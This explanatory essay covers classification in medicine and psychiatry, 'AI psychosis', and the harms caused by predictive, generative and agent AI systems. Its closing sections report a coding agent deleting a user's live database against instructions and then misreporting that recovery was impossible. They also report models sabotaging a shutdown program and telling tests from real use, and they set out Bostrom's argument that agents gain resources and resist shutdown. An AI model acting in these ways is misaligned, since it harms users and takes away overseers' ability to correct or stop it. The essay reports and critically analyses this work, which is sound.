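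Type 2 diabetes is so broad that many researchers suspect it needs splitting. *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes* (Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues, 2018) analysed 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden. It used six measurements: age at diagnosis, body mass index, long-term blood sugar, estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance, and the presence of an antibody that signals an immune attack on the pancreas. Patients with the antibody formed one group. The researchers sorted the others into four groups with a standard procedure that treats each patient as a point, assigns each point to the nearest of four centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.

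| Subgroup | Share of patients | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | Antibody present, early onset, too little insulin |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | Similar, but without the antibody |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | High body weight, poor response to insulin |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | High body weight without marked insulin resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | Older patients with modest abnormalities |

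This procedure will divide any population into four, even one that varies smoothly, so the groups need other evidence to support them. The groups stayed stable when the researchers resampled the data 2,000 times, and similar groups appeared in three other cohorts from Sweden and Finland. They also differed in ways that the six measurements did not guarantee. Insulin-resistant patients had a higher risk of kidney disease than patients in the two mild groups, although doctors had prescribed similar treatment to all three groups, and insulin-deficient patients had the highest risk of eye damage.

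*Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes* counts 22 later studies that found the same four groups among patients without the antibody, and 12 that reproduced links between the groups and outcomes such as complications or death. The 12 are stronger evidence, because two populations with a similar mix of ages and weights could produce similar groups even if the groups had no medical meaning.

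The groups are less clearly useful for choosing a treatment. In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) reanalysed a trial that had randomly assigned patients to one of three kinds of drug. They found the same groups again, and the groups responded differently to the drugs. Insulin-resistant patients did particularly well on thiazolidinediones, which make the body more sensitive to insulin, and patients with mild age-related diabetes did well on sulfonylureas, which make the pancreas release more insulin.

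However, simpler information worked as well or better. Age at diagnosis alone explained 9% of the variation in how fast patients' blood sugar worsened, while the groups explained 8%. For chronic kidney disease, a routine measure of kidney function at the start of the trial explained 18% of the variation, and the groups 1%. After adjusting for that measure, the researchers found no evidence that the groups differed in how soon patients developed the disease.

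Dennis and colleagues then built two rules for choosing a drug, one based only on a patient's group and the other on the patient's sex, age at diagnosis, weight relative to height and long-term blood sugar. They tested both on data from a second trial by comparing patients who happened to have received the drug a rule selected with those who had not. The rule based on individual features was better at identifying who would benefit, probably because the group rule makes the same prediction for everyone in a group, including people close to its edge. The trials tested only three kinds of drug and excluded people with clear kidney problems, so the groups might work better for other drugs or patients. *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus* links the groups more strongly to particular complications, which may be reason enough to monitor some patients more closely. But a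 category can be repeatable and predict something, and still be a worse basis for treatment than the measurements used to define it.

### The BRAF mutation

Cancers raise the opposite problem, because tumours in different organs can share a mutation. The BRAF gene codes for a protein that relays growth signals inside the cell. A mutation at one position in the protein, V600, leaves it switched on, so the cell keeps receiving the signal to divide. About half of melanomas and roughly a tenth of colorectal cancers have a BRAF mutation. The drug vemurafenib blocks the mutant protein, so there was reason to hope it would work in both.

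In *Improved Survival with Vemurafenib in Melanoma with BRAF V600E Mutation* (2011), Chapman, Hauschild and colleagues reported that tumours shrank substantially in 48% of melanoma patients on the drug, compared with 5% on chemotherapy. Kopetz, Desai and colleagues then gave it to 21 people with colorectal cancer and the same mutation, and one of them responded, or 5% (*Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib in Patients With Metastatic BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer*, 2015). The second trial was small, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If the true response rate had been 48%, the chance of seeing at most one response would have been

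0.52²¹ + 21 × 0.48 × 0.52²⁰ ≈ 0.00002

or about one in 45,000. Nor can earlier treatment account for the gap, since a separate trial in melanoma patients who had already had other drugs found a response rate of 53%.

Prahallad, Sun and colleagues found an explanation in laboratory experiments (*Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR*, 2012). EGFR is a receptor on the cell surface that also sends growth signals. In colorectal cancer cells, blocking BRAF removes a brake on EGFR, which becomes active and keeps the cells dividing. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, so they can't resist the drug this way. When the researchers made melanoma cells produce more EGFR, those cells also became resistant.

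This suggested blocking both proteins at once. In a trial reported in 2019, a BRAF inhibitor combined with an antibody against EGFR produced responses in 20% of patients with colorectal cancer, compared with 2% on standard treatment. The response rate was still far below that in melanoma.

A full description of the colorectal cancer's mechanism includes EGFR, so a defender of the mechanism view can correctly say that the two cancers never had the same mechanism. But researchers learned to include EGFR largely because the drug had failed. A shared mechanism is a good reason to try a shared remedy, but surrounding conditions can still make the remedy fail. Two AI products with the same faulty model could also differ in their surrounding conditions, so a repair that works in one would need to be tested again in the other.

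Sometimes one drug does work against cancers of different organs. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved pembrolizumab for advanced solid tumours in any organ if the cells had lost the ability to repair certain copying errors in their DNA. Such cells build up many mutations and make abnormal proteins that the immune system can recognise, and the drug removes a restraint on immune cells. Among the 149 patients whose results supported the approval, 36% of those with colorectal cancer responded, as did 46% of those with other cancers. In 2018 the agency approved larotrectinib for solid tumours with another marker, a fusion involving one of the NTRK genes. In a trial of 55 patients with 17 types of tumour, 75% responded.

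BRAF falls between these cases. Vemurafenib produced responses in 42% of lung cancer patients with the mutation, so melanoma was not the only cancer that responded. In 2022 the agency approved two other drugs, dabrafenib and trametinib, to be used together for advanced solid tumours with the V600E mutation when earlier treatment has failed and no good alternative remains. The approval excludes colorectal cancer.

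## What happens when the causes are unknown, as in psychiatry?

Cancer researchers worked out why vemurafenib failed against colorectal tumours by studying the proteins in the cells. Psychiatrists rarely have anything comparable to study. With few exceptions, nobody has found a mechanism that produces the symptoms of schizophrenia, depression or anxiety, so psychiatrists have had to find other ways to decide which patients have the same condition.

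In 1980, the American Psychiatric Association dealt with unknown causes by giving each disorder a checklist in the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III). Under the current list for major depression, a person must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The list excludes a few causes, such as drugs, but otherwise does not specify why the person is depressed.

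DSM-III left causes out because psychiatrists could not agree on them. *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026) quotes the committee planning the next edition, which recalls "several conflicting hypotheses about causal mechanisms" and little data to decide between them. A psychoanalyst and a biologist could use the same checklist without agreeing on what caused a disorder. Psychiatrists also disagreed about who had which disorder. In the 1960s, those in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than those in London, even in similar patients, and explicit criteria offered a way to reduce such differences.

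### Reliability and validity

A category is reliable if different people classify the same case alike, and valid if it picks out something real. Two nurses with good thermometers will nearly always agree about who has a fever, but fever has many unrelated causes, so it is a reliable category without being a valid disease. Validity is harder to achieve without reliability, because if clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, the people diagnosed with it are probably a mixed group, and researchers have little reason to expect them to respond to the same treatment.

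DSM-III was designed for reliability, in the hope that validity would follow. Psychiatrists already had a list of ways to check validity, which *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) summarises. Patients with a valid diagnosis should be clearly distinguishable from patients with other disorders, and their illness should follow a similar course, respond to similar treatment, run in families and show up in similar laboratory results. These criteria test projectability, because the diagnostic checklist mentions hardly any of them.

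The usual measure of reliability is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. If their diagnoses were unrelated, they would both say yes to 9% of the patients (0.3 × 0.3) and both say no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they actually cover:

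kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 70 patients, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Before the fifth edition (DSM-5) appeared in 2013, researchers measured a version of kappa at 11 academic centres. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions in their usual way, then completed a computerised checklist. The table gives some of the results for adults.

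| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

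Depression is one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, and its figure is about the same as the one in the invented example. The criteria for depression had not changed from the previous edition, so new wording can't explain the figure.

The researchers suspected that part of the trouble came from patients who met the criteria for several disorders at once. One clinician might split such a patient's symptoms into post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another lumped them all under post-traumatic stress disorder. The two would agree on that diagnosis but disagree on the other three. DSM-III had dealt with this by ranking the disorders, so that a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression overrode one of generalised anxiety. Later editions dropped most of these rules because the rules lost useful information about patients.

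Kappa also depends on who makes the diagnosis and how. For bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* contrasts the 0.46 for schizophrenia with 0.87 in trials of the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, and attributes the gap mainly to the design of the trials. A single kappa for a diagnosis can therefore mislead, and the same caution applies to the diagnostic manuals some researchers have written for AI models.

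### A thousand kinds of depression

A diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of the two main ones, which allows 227 combinations. Two patients can both qualify while sharing only one symptom. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, counted the combinations among 3,703 depressed outpatients. They treated some opposites, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much, as different symptoms, and found 1,030 combinations. The most common one described only 1.8% of the patients, and 501 combinations occurred in just one patient each.

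A count like this can exaggerate how mixed a category is. National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* describes a reply by Spiller and colleagues (2024), who counted how many patients had one of the most common symptom profiles. Among 46,259 people with probable depression, the ten most common profiles covered 55.4%. For generalised anxiety, the figure was 84.9%. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* likewise found that eight profiles covered 55.6% of cases, and that a quarter of the people had all nine symptoms.

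Spiller's team used a nine-item questionnaire, which gives far fewer possible profiles than the more detailed measure Fried and Nesse used. Counting profiles also ignores how much they overlap, so it treats two people who differ on one symptom as just as different as two who differ on seven. The counts do show that people with the same depression score can have quite different problems, but researchers would need evidence about causes or treatment to tell whether those people have different illnesses.

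### Four alternatives to the checklist

Around 2010 the US National Institute of Mental Health began a project called the Research Domain Criteria, which asks researchers to study processes, such as the response to threat or reward, instead of the manual's diagnoses. They use measures that range from genes and brain activity to behaviour. The reasoning is that if one diagnosis covers several mechanisms, a study of everyone with that diagnosis will average them together and may not detect any of them.

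The most encouraging results of this kind come from grouping patients in ways that cut across or divide the old diagnoses. Psychiatry at the Margins describes a research consortium that used brain recordings, scans, eye movements and cognitive tests to sort people with psychosis into three "biotypes", which did not match the traditional diagnoses. In depression, about a quarter of patients show reduced activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control. These patients tend to respond poorly to the most common type of antidepressant but benefit from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain.

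The main objection is that clinicians still can't use much of this after years of research. The committee planning the next manual concedes that, apart from recent progress with Alzheimer's disease, no biological marker is accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. The new groups would also have to guide treatment better than simpler information about the patient does, which the diabetes subgroups failed to do.

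The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, also starts from symptoms but groups them statistically. Researchers ask large numbers of people about their symptoms, find which ones are correlated, and arrange them in levels. Distress and fear, for example, are separate dimensions within a broader "internalising" dimension. A patient gets a score on each dimension, so someone who meets the criteria for both depression and generalised anxiety may simply have a high score for distress. Psychiatry at the Margins reports that these broad dimensions are more stable than the manual's categories and have stronger links to outside measures.

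Clinicians object that they have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug. This objection seems answerable, since doctors already choose cut-offs for blood pressure according to the risk of heart disease. A more serious limitation is that HiTOP, like Slater's stable clusters, describes which symptoms occur together but not why, so it may give no guidance about a new treatment.

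Some researchers go one level higher and propose a "p factor", a single general tendency towards mental disorder of every kind. Their statistical models separate what all disorders share from what only some share. Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, defends the idea and notes that the general factor appears to predict clinically relevant outcomes.

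Critics doubt that the factor corresponds to anything in the patient, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose researchers measure 11 disorders and every pair has a correlation of 0.28. The best single dimension then accounts for

(1 + 10 × 0.28) / 11 ≈ 35%

of the total variation. The result depends only on the correlations. It would be the same if one cause lay behind all 11 disorders, if the disorders caused one another, or if the same people tended to say yes to every question. Pettersson accepts that it is very difficult to work back from such data to the process that produced them. A general factor in the behaviour of language models would need the same scrutiny.

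### Symptoms that cause each other

The fourth alternative has no common cause. Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, begins with a lung tumour, which makes a patient cough blood, feel pain and run short of breath. Removing the tumour relieves all three. Borsboom suggests that psychiatrists haven't found an equivalent of the tumour because it doesn't exist, and that symptoms can cause one another. A person who thinks that others can read their mind may become suspicious and avoid people. They then meet no one who might correct the belief, and it grows stronger. On this view the symptoms are parts of the disorder, as Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) put it in a commentary, rather than effects of a hidden illness.

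Borsboom uses the theory to explain why a disorder can outlast whatever set it off. For example, four symptoms might all affect one another, each switching on when the total push on it reaches 2. A bereavement pushes each symptom by 3, so all four switch on. If every active symptom also pushes each of the others by 1, then after the effect of the bereavement fades, each symptom still receives a push of 3 from the other three, and the person stays ill. If the connections are half as strong, each receives only 1.5 and all four switch off. Borsboom thinks this may be the difference between depression and normal grief, which can look identical at first.

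In the strongly connected network of this invented example, suppressing one symptom has no lasting effect, because the other three keep each other going and switch it back on when treatment stops. Suppressing two leaves the other two with a push of only 1 each, so all four symptoms stop and don't come back. If a common cause were responsible, the symptoms would return when treatment ended.

The theory also accounts for the overlap between diagnoses, since a symptom of one disorder can cause symptoms of another. For example, insomnia in someone with post-traumatic stress disorder can cause fatigue and poor concentration, which are also symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety.

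The evidence that symptoms cause one another is mostly indirect. Borsboom points out that many pairs of symptoms remain correlated when researchers hold all the other symptoms constant. But a hidden common cause could produce the same correlations, because the other symptoms are imperfect signs of it, and holding them constant doesn't hold the cause constant. Borsboom also argues that it seems natural for sleeplessness to cause fatigue. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* raises the objection that what makes sense to us is not always a reliable guide to causes. Trials that treat one symptom and track the rest would be better evidence, and their results could differ between disorders.

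### Genes and the next manual

Geneticists can test the manual's boundaries without knowing the mechanisms, by checking whether variants that raise the risk of one disorder also raise the risk of another. A genetic correlation of 1 means that the effects of common variants on two disorders line up completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* cites a correlation of 0.68 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which the manual has always separated, and an average of 0.28 across all pairs of 11 diagnoses. Parkinson's and Alzheimer's diseases, by contrast, remained genetically distinct.

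In December 2025 Grotzinger and colleagues published a larger analysis of 14 disorders in *Nature*. A co-author says that five genomic factors capture the disorders' shared genetic basis (AlphaGalileo, *New global study maps shared genetic roots of 14 psychiatric conditions*). *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* refitted a five-factor model to updated data and described the factors as compulsive disorders; schizophrenia and bipolar disorder; neurodevelopmental disorders; internalising disorders; and substance use.

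This favours groupings broader than the manual's diagnoses but narrower than a single p factor. It does not identify what the groups have in common. A variant might affect a process behind two disorders, or it might cause only one, which then causes the other, as Borsboom describes. The correlations also do not rule out the individual diagnoses. *Specificity of Polygenic Scores for Psychiatric Disorders Beyond Transdiagnostic Genetic Risk* points out that they are well below 1, which suggests that each disorder has genetic influences of its own.

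The American Psychiatric Association now plans to combine several of these approaches. Its January 2026 roadmap for the DSM would divide an assessment into four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many diagnoses. A clinician who knew little about a patient could record a broad category such as psychosis and make it more specific later. According to WBHM (2026), the manual will become an online "living document", with no strict timeline.

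Psychiatry at the Margins reports that the committee no longer wants to stay silent about causes and accepts that the manual's diagnoses are not natural kinds. The committee defends them as practical tools that clinicians need now, even though they are imperfect. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) objects that this again leaves validity unresolved. The objection is partly right, because reserving a place for biological markers that haven't been found won't make a diagnosis valid. Still, clinicians have to name a patient's problem before its cause is known, and a manual that allows broad, provisional labels at least makes it clearer how much is unknown.

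### Looping effects

People, unlike beryllium, may change in response to being classified. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect" in which people learn how experts have classified them and alter how they behave or understand themselves, and the experts then have to revise the classification.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality disorder. A few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, and books, films and television made it famous. At first, patients reported two or three personalities. Within about a decade, according to Hacking, the average was 17, and therapists had come to expect large numbers and to look for them. The patients' distress was real throughout, but they expressed it differently as the diagnosis changed.

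It is hard to show that a loop has occurred, because defenders of the diagnosis could say that a rise in recorded cases may partly reflect better detection of patients whom psychiatrists had previously missed. Another objection is that bacteria also change after doctors classify and treat them, because resistant strains survive. Hacking answers that the loop works partly through a person's awareness of the label, which has no equivalent in bacteria.

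Looping limits how well findings about a category apply to later members, much as redesigning a product does. A finding about patients in 1975 may not hold for patients who grew up with the diagnosis. Looping can also hold a category together, if people with a label come to resemble one another because they share it.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists and researchers have recently proposed a new category for psychiatry, "AI psychosis". *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the appearance or worsening of psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged interaction with generative AI. The paper suggests that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" (LLM stands for large language model) may be more precise, but keeps the familiar term for simplicity.

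They also tested how eight models responded to a simulated user whose delusions grew over 12 messages. A clinician wrote the 16 scripts. Another model scored each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for agreeing with it or adding to it. The average score was 0.91, and the models' averages ranged from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models suggested seeking help in 37% of the turns where that was appropriate, and they did worse when the scripts only hinted at the delusion or the planned harm. No patients took part, so the test could not establish whether chatbots make anyone psychotic, and developers have released newer models since.

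*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) argues that the 2025 definition is too broad. Someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after weeks with a chatbot would meet it. But that person usually still knows the worry is excessive and has not lost touch with shared reality, so "psychosis" is the wrong word.

A separate objection applies to grouping cases by what the delusion is about, such as a chatbot that is conscious, divine or in love with the user. Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each lead a person to believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but these disorders can need different treatment. Delusions about AI could likewise occur in several disorders. Delusions about technology are also not new. In 1810 a physician described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

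A category for delusions about AI would fit the harm poorly. It would leave out the man with the coded messages, whose delusion is about strangers, even though a chatbot strengthened it. It would also include someone who had never used a chatbot but was convinced that one was watching them.

The term "AI-induced psychosis" avoids that problem by naming a cause, but then somebody has to show that AI is the cause. Nielsen and Osler doubt it, partly because so many people use chatbots that they would expect far more cases if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy users. But chatbots could cause many cases without anyone noticing. Suppose 100 million people use chatbots and 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year anyway. Then 25,000 users would develop it each year by coincidence. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, only careful counting would reveal the 2,500 extra cases.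 By the same arithmetic, a few dozen news stories can't show that chatbots cause psychosis either.

Other researchers keep the term but make weaker claims with it. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses it only as a descriptive label. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a provisional mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. This resembles Borsboom's loop of suspicion and isolation, except that the isolated person has a companion that agrees with them. Nielsen and Osler also take sycophancy seriously, and worry that users may lose touch with the reality other people share while feeling that they still share it with someone.

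Nielsen and Osler see one good reason to keep the phrase: it draws public attention to the companies that design chatbots. But they fear it will shame users into hiding their experiences from relatives and doctors who could help. If so, the label would change the people it describes, as Hacking warned.

A psychiatrist treating the man with the coded messages needs to know whether he has schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a brief psychotic episode, while the company that built his chatbot needs to know which replies strengthened his belief. The company could group his case with those of users who have quite different diagnoses, then make the chatbot less sycophantic and check whether these users do better. That experiment would do more to show whether their cases belong together than further argument over the name would.

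## How does each kind of system cause harm?

Making a chatbot less sycophantic might help many of its users, whatever their diagnoses, but it wouldn't help a patient ranked too low by a hospital's cost-based score. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think the word "AI" obscures differences like this one. They imagine a world where every form of transport is called a "vehicle" and fraudsters do well because customers can't tell which claims to believe. They say that generative and predictive AI "couldn't be more different" in how they work, what people use them for, who uses them and how they fail.

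Bender (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence* that the label was a marketing term from the start. In the 1950s, John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a name that would tie together a varied list of research problems and appeal to a funder. Bender thinks the label still helps sell products because it suggests that one technology can both fold proteins and play chess.

A category can be real even if its name has a doubtful history. We get better evidence for splitting the category by tracing how each kind of system's design leads to harm.

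### Predictive systems

The developer of a predictive system picks an outcome, collects records of people whose outcomes it knows, and fits a model that forecasts the outcome for new people. An organisation then chooses a cut-off and treats people above and below it differently. The harm can start with a badly chosen outcome, as it did with the hospital score, but even a well-chosen outcome may be very hard to forecast.

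*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) tested this in a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. The 160 teams received data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables per family covering a child's life from birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

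The organisers scored the entries with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everybody. A score of 0 is no better than predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

To see how little 0.05 is, suppose that one family in ten will lose its home and that the forecasts are well calibrated, so that 20% of the families with a 20% forecast lose their homes, and so on. The families who lose their homes will then have received an average forecast of 14.5%, and the others 9.5%. Any cut-off would miss many evictions or flag many families who would keep their homes.

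Complex methods hardly helped. A model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 484 outcomes for the same families, because the original six might have been an unlucky choice, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income (R² of 0.53) and the child's height (0.62).

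These studies may understate how accurately a system in use can predict. They forecast six years ahead from data on a few thousand families, while social service agencies often forecast only weeks or months ahead and may have far more records. But the agencies usually know less about each person, and their models are applied to later cases, where old patterns may no longer hold.

More records would not always solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three defendants of the same age with the same criminal and family histories. One is deeply remorseful, another was arrested by mistake, and the third is eager to finish the crime. A score based on those histories has to be the same for all three. Events after the forecast matter too. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families to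 learn why people's lives turn out differently from what their records would suggest.

**Predictions that change the outcome**

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

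Developers normally look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the population that results from using it, the developer should minimise

performative risk(θ) = average error of model θ on D(θ)

In practice, developers retrain by fitting each new model to the population that the last one produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process settles at a stable point where further retraining doesn't change the model. One condition is that a small change to the model has only a small effect on people.

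A stable model can still do harm. Suppose that 9% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, but the bank charges them more as its forecast of their risk rises, and each percentage point of forecast risk adds a quarter of a point to the default rate. If the bank first forecasts 9%, then 11.25% default. It retrains and forecasts 11.25%, and about 11.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 12%, because 9 + 0.25 × 12 = 12. The forecast is now exactly right, but the extra interest causes a quarter of the defaults. A better proxy objective would not fix this, because the bank is already predicting default, which is the outcome it cares about.

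In medicine, a model's accuracy can hide the harm it causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital treats only those with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited now die sooner than before, which widens the gap between the two groups and makes the model look better at telling them apart. A trial comparing how long patients live with and without the model would reveal the harm that an accuracy check misses.

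A wrong forecast does more damage when the person it affects can't get anyone to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an 85-year-old American whose insurer used software that predicted she would be ready to leave care in 17 days. After 17 days, she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help, but the insurer stopped paying.

Patients have been suing UnitedHealth over a similar program, nH Predict, since November 2023 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*). They allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*), and in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the program. UnitedHealth has said that the program guides care and does not decide coverage. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90% can't be taken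 as the program's error rate, as some people have described it. It does suggest that some patients who never appealed would have won.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that decisions based on such forecasts share a set of flaws, and that we should treat any use of them as illegitimate until the developer explains how it avoids those flaws. The person affected needs more than an explanation of the score. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that a decision can be correct given the available information and the level of error its makers accept, and still be wrong about the individual. That individual needs someone with the authority to consider facts the score left out, and ideally an insurer that keeps paying until the appeal is over.

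### Generative models

Developers train a language model to continue text plausibly and then adjust it so that people rate its answers highly. Its output can cause harm only when somebody believes or uses it.

Some of the harm comes from false content. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that models make things up partly because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses a stranger's birthday will on average outscore one that admits ignorance. Suppose the test also took away three points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right would then earn

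p − 3(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. Developers can therefore intervene in how they train and score models, and readers can intervene later by checking an answer before they act on it.

Checking a model's output for falsehoods does not prevent harm when someone uses it to commit a crime, because better output is more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people without their consent, although nobody has systematic data on how common this is. Groups associated with governments have used AI tools in cyberattacks. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

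A company can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can close suspicious accounts. Neither measure stops a criminal who removes the safeguards from a freely available model and runs it on their own computer. Society then has to intervene after the model produces its output. For example, a bank can delay an unusual transfer, and a company that makes DNA to order can check what customers order.

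A chatbot can also harm its users even when its answers are accurate and nobody has bad aims. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that people who rely on chatbots too much lose skills, and that heavy use also affects their social lives. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment on skills with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints rather than answers, and some with neither. The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without help they did 17% worse than students who had practised without a chatbot. The version that gave hints largely avoided this loss.

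That intervention changed how the chatbot conducted a conversation, and a company would have to change the same thing in cases of "AI psychosis". A filter that checks each reply separately for forbidden content could easily miss both problems.

### Agents

An agent can do damage even if nobody believes its output, because it acts on its own. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from the live ones.

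The number of steps makes such mistakes hard to prevent by review alone. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Most mistakes do little harm, and an agent can correct many of them itself, so having a person approve every step would be wasteful. Approval is most useful just before an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a file, paying a bill or sending a message. Testing an agent before release is also useful, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Limits on what the agent can access still work if it behaves differently after release.

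**Reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.** In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued, more speculatively, that capable agents with very different goals would have reasons to take the same intermediate steps. An agent trying to cure a disease, win chess tournaments or run a shop would usually do better with more money and computing power, and it would fail if somebody switched it off too early. It would have these reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown even if it didn't fear death, value power for its own sake or have a hostile goal.

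In a simple model, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its preferences over the ten outcomes are in random order, shutdown will come first only one time in ten. In the other nine cases, the agent has a reason to stay on.

The weak point in Bostrom's argument is its assumption about random goals. Developers can train an agent to accept shutdown, or give it a small task for which extra resources are useless. Resisting shutdown is also risky, since an agent that tries and fails may achieve less than one that cooperates. The argument is therefore a reason to check whether capable agents resist shutdown or seek extra resources, but we can't use it to predict how often they will.

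Researchers have found something similar in experiments. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a program would shut down their computer before they had finished. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the program, even when explicitly told not to interfere.

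Researchers disagree about why the models did so. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) repeated an earlier version of the experiment and suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they required the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. If ambiguity is the whole explanation, clearer instructions should solve the problem, but if Bostrom's argument applies, they may not be enough for a more capable agent. A shutdown mechanism that the agent cannot alter would help in either case.

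### What changes as the systems improve?

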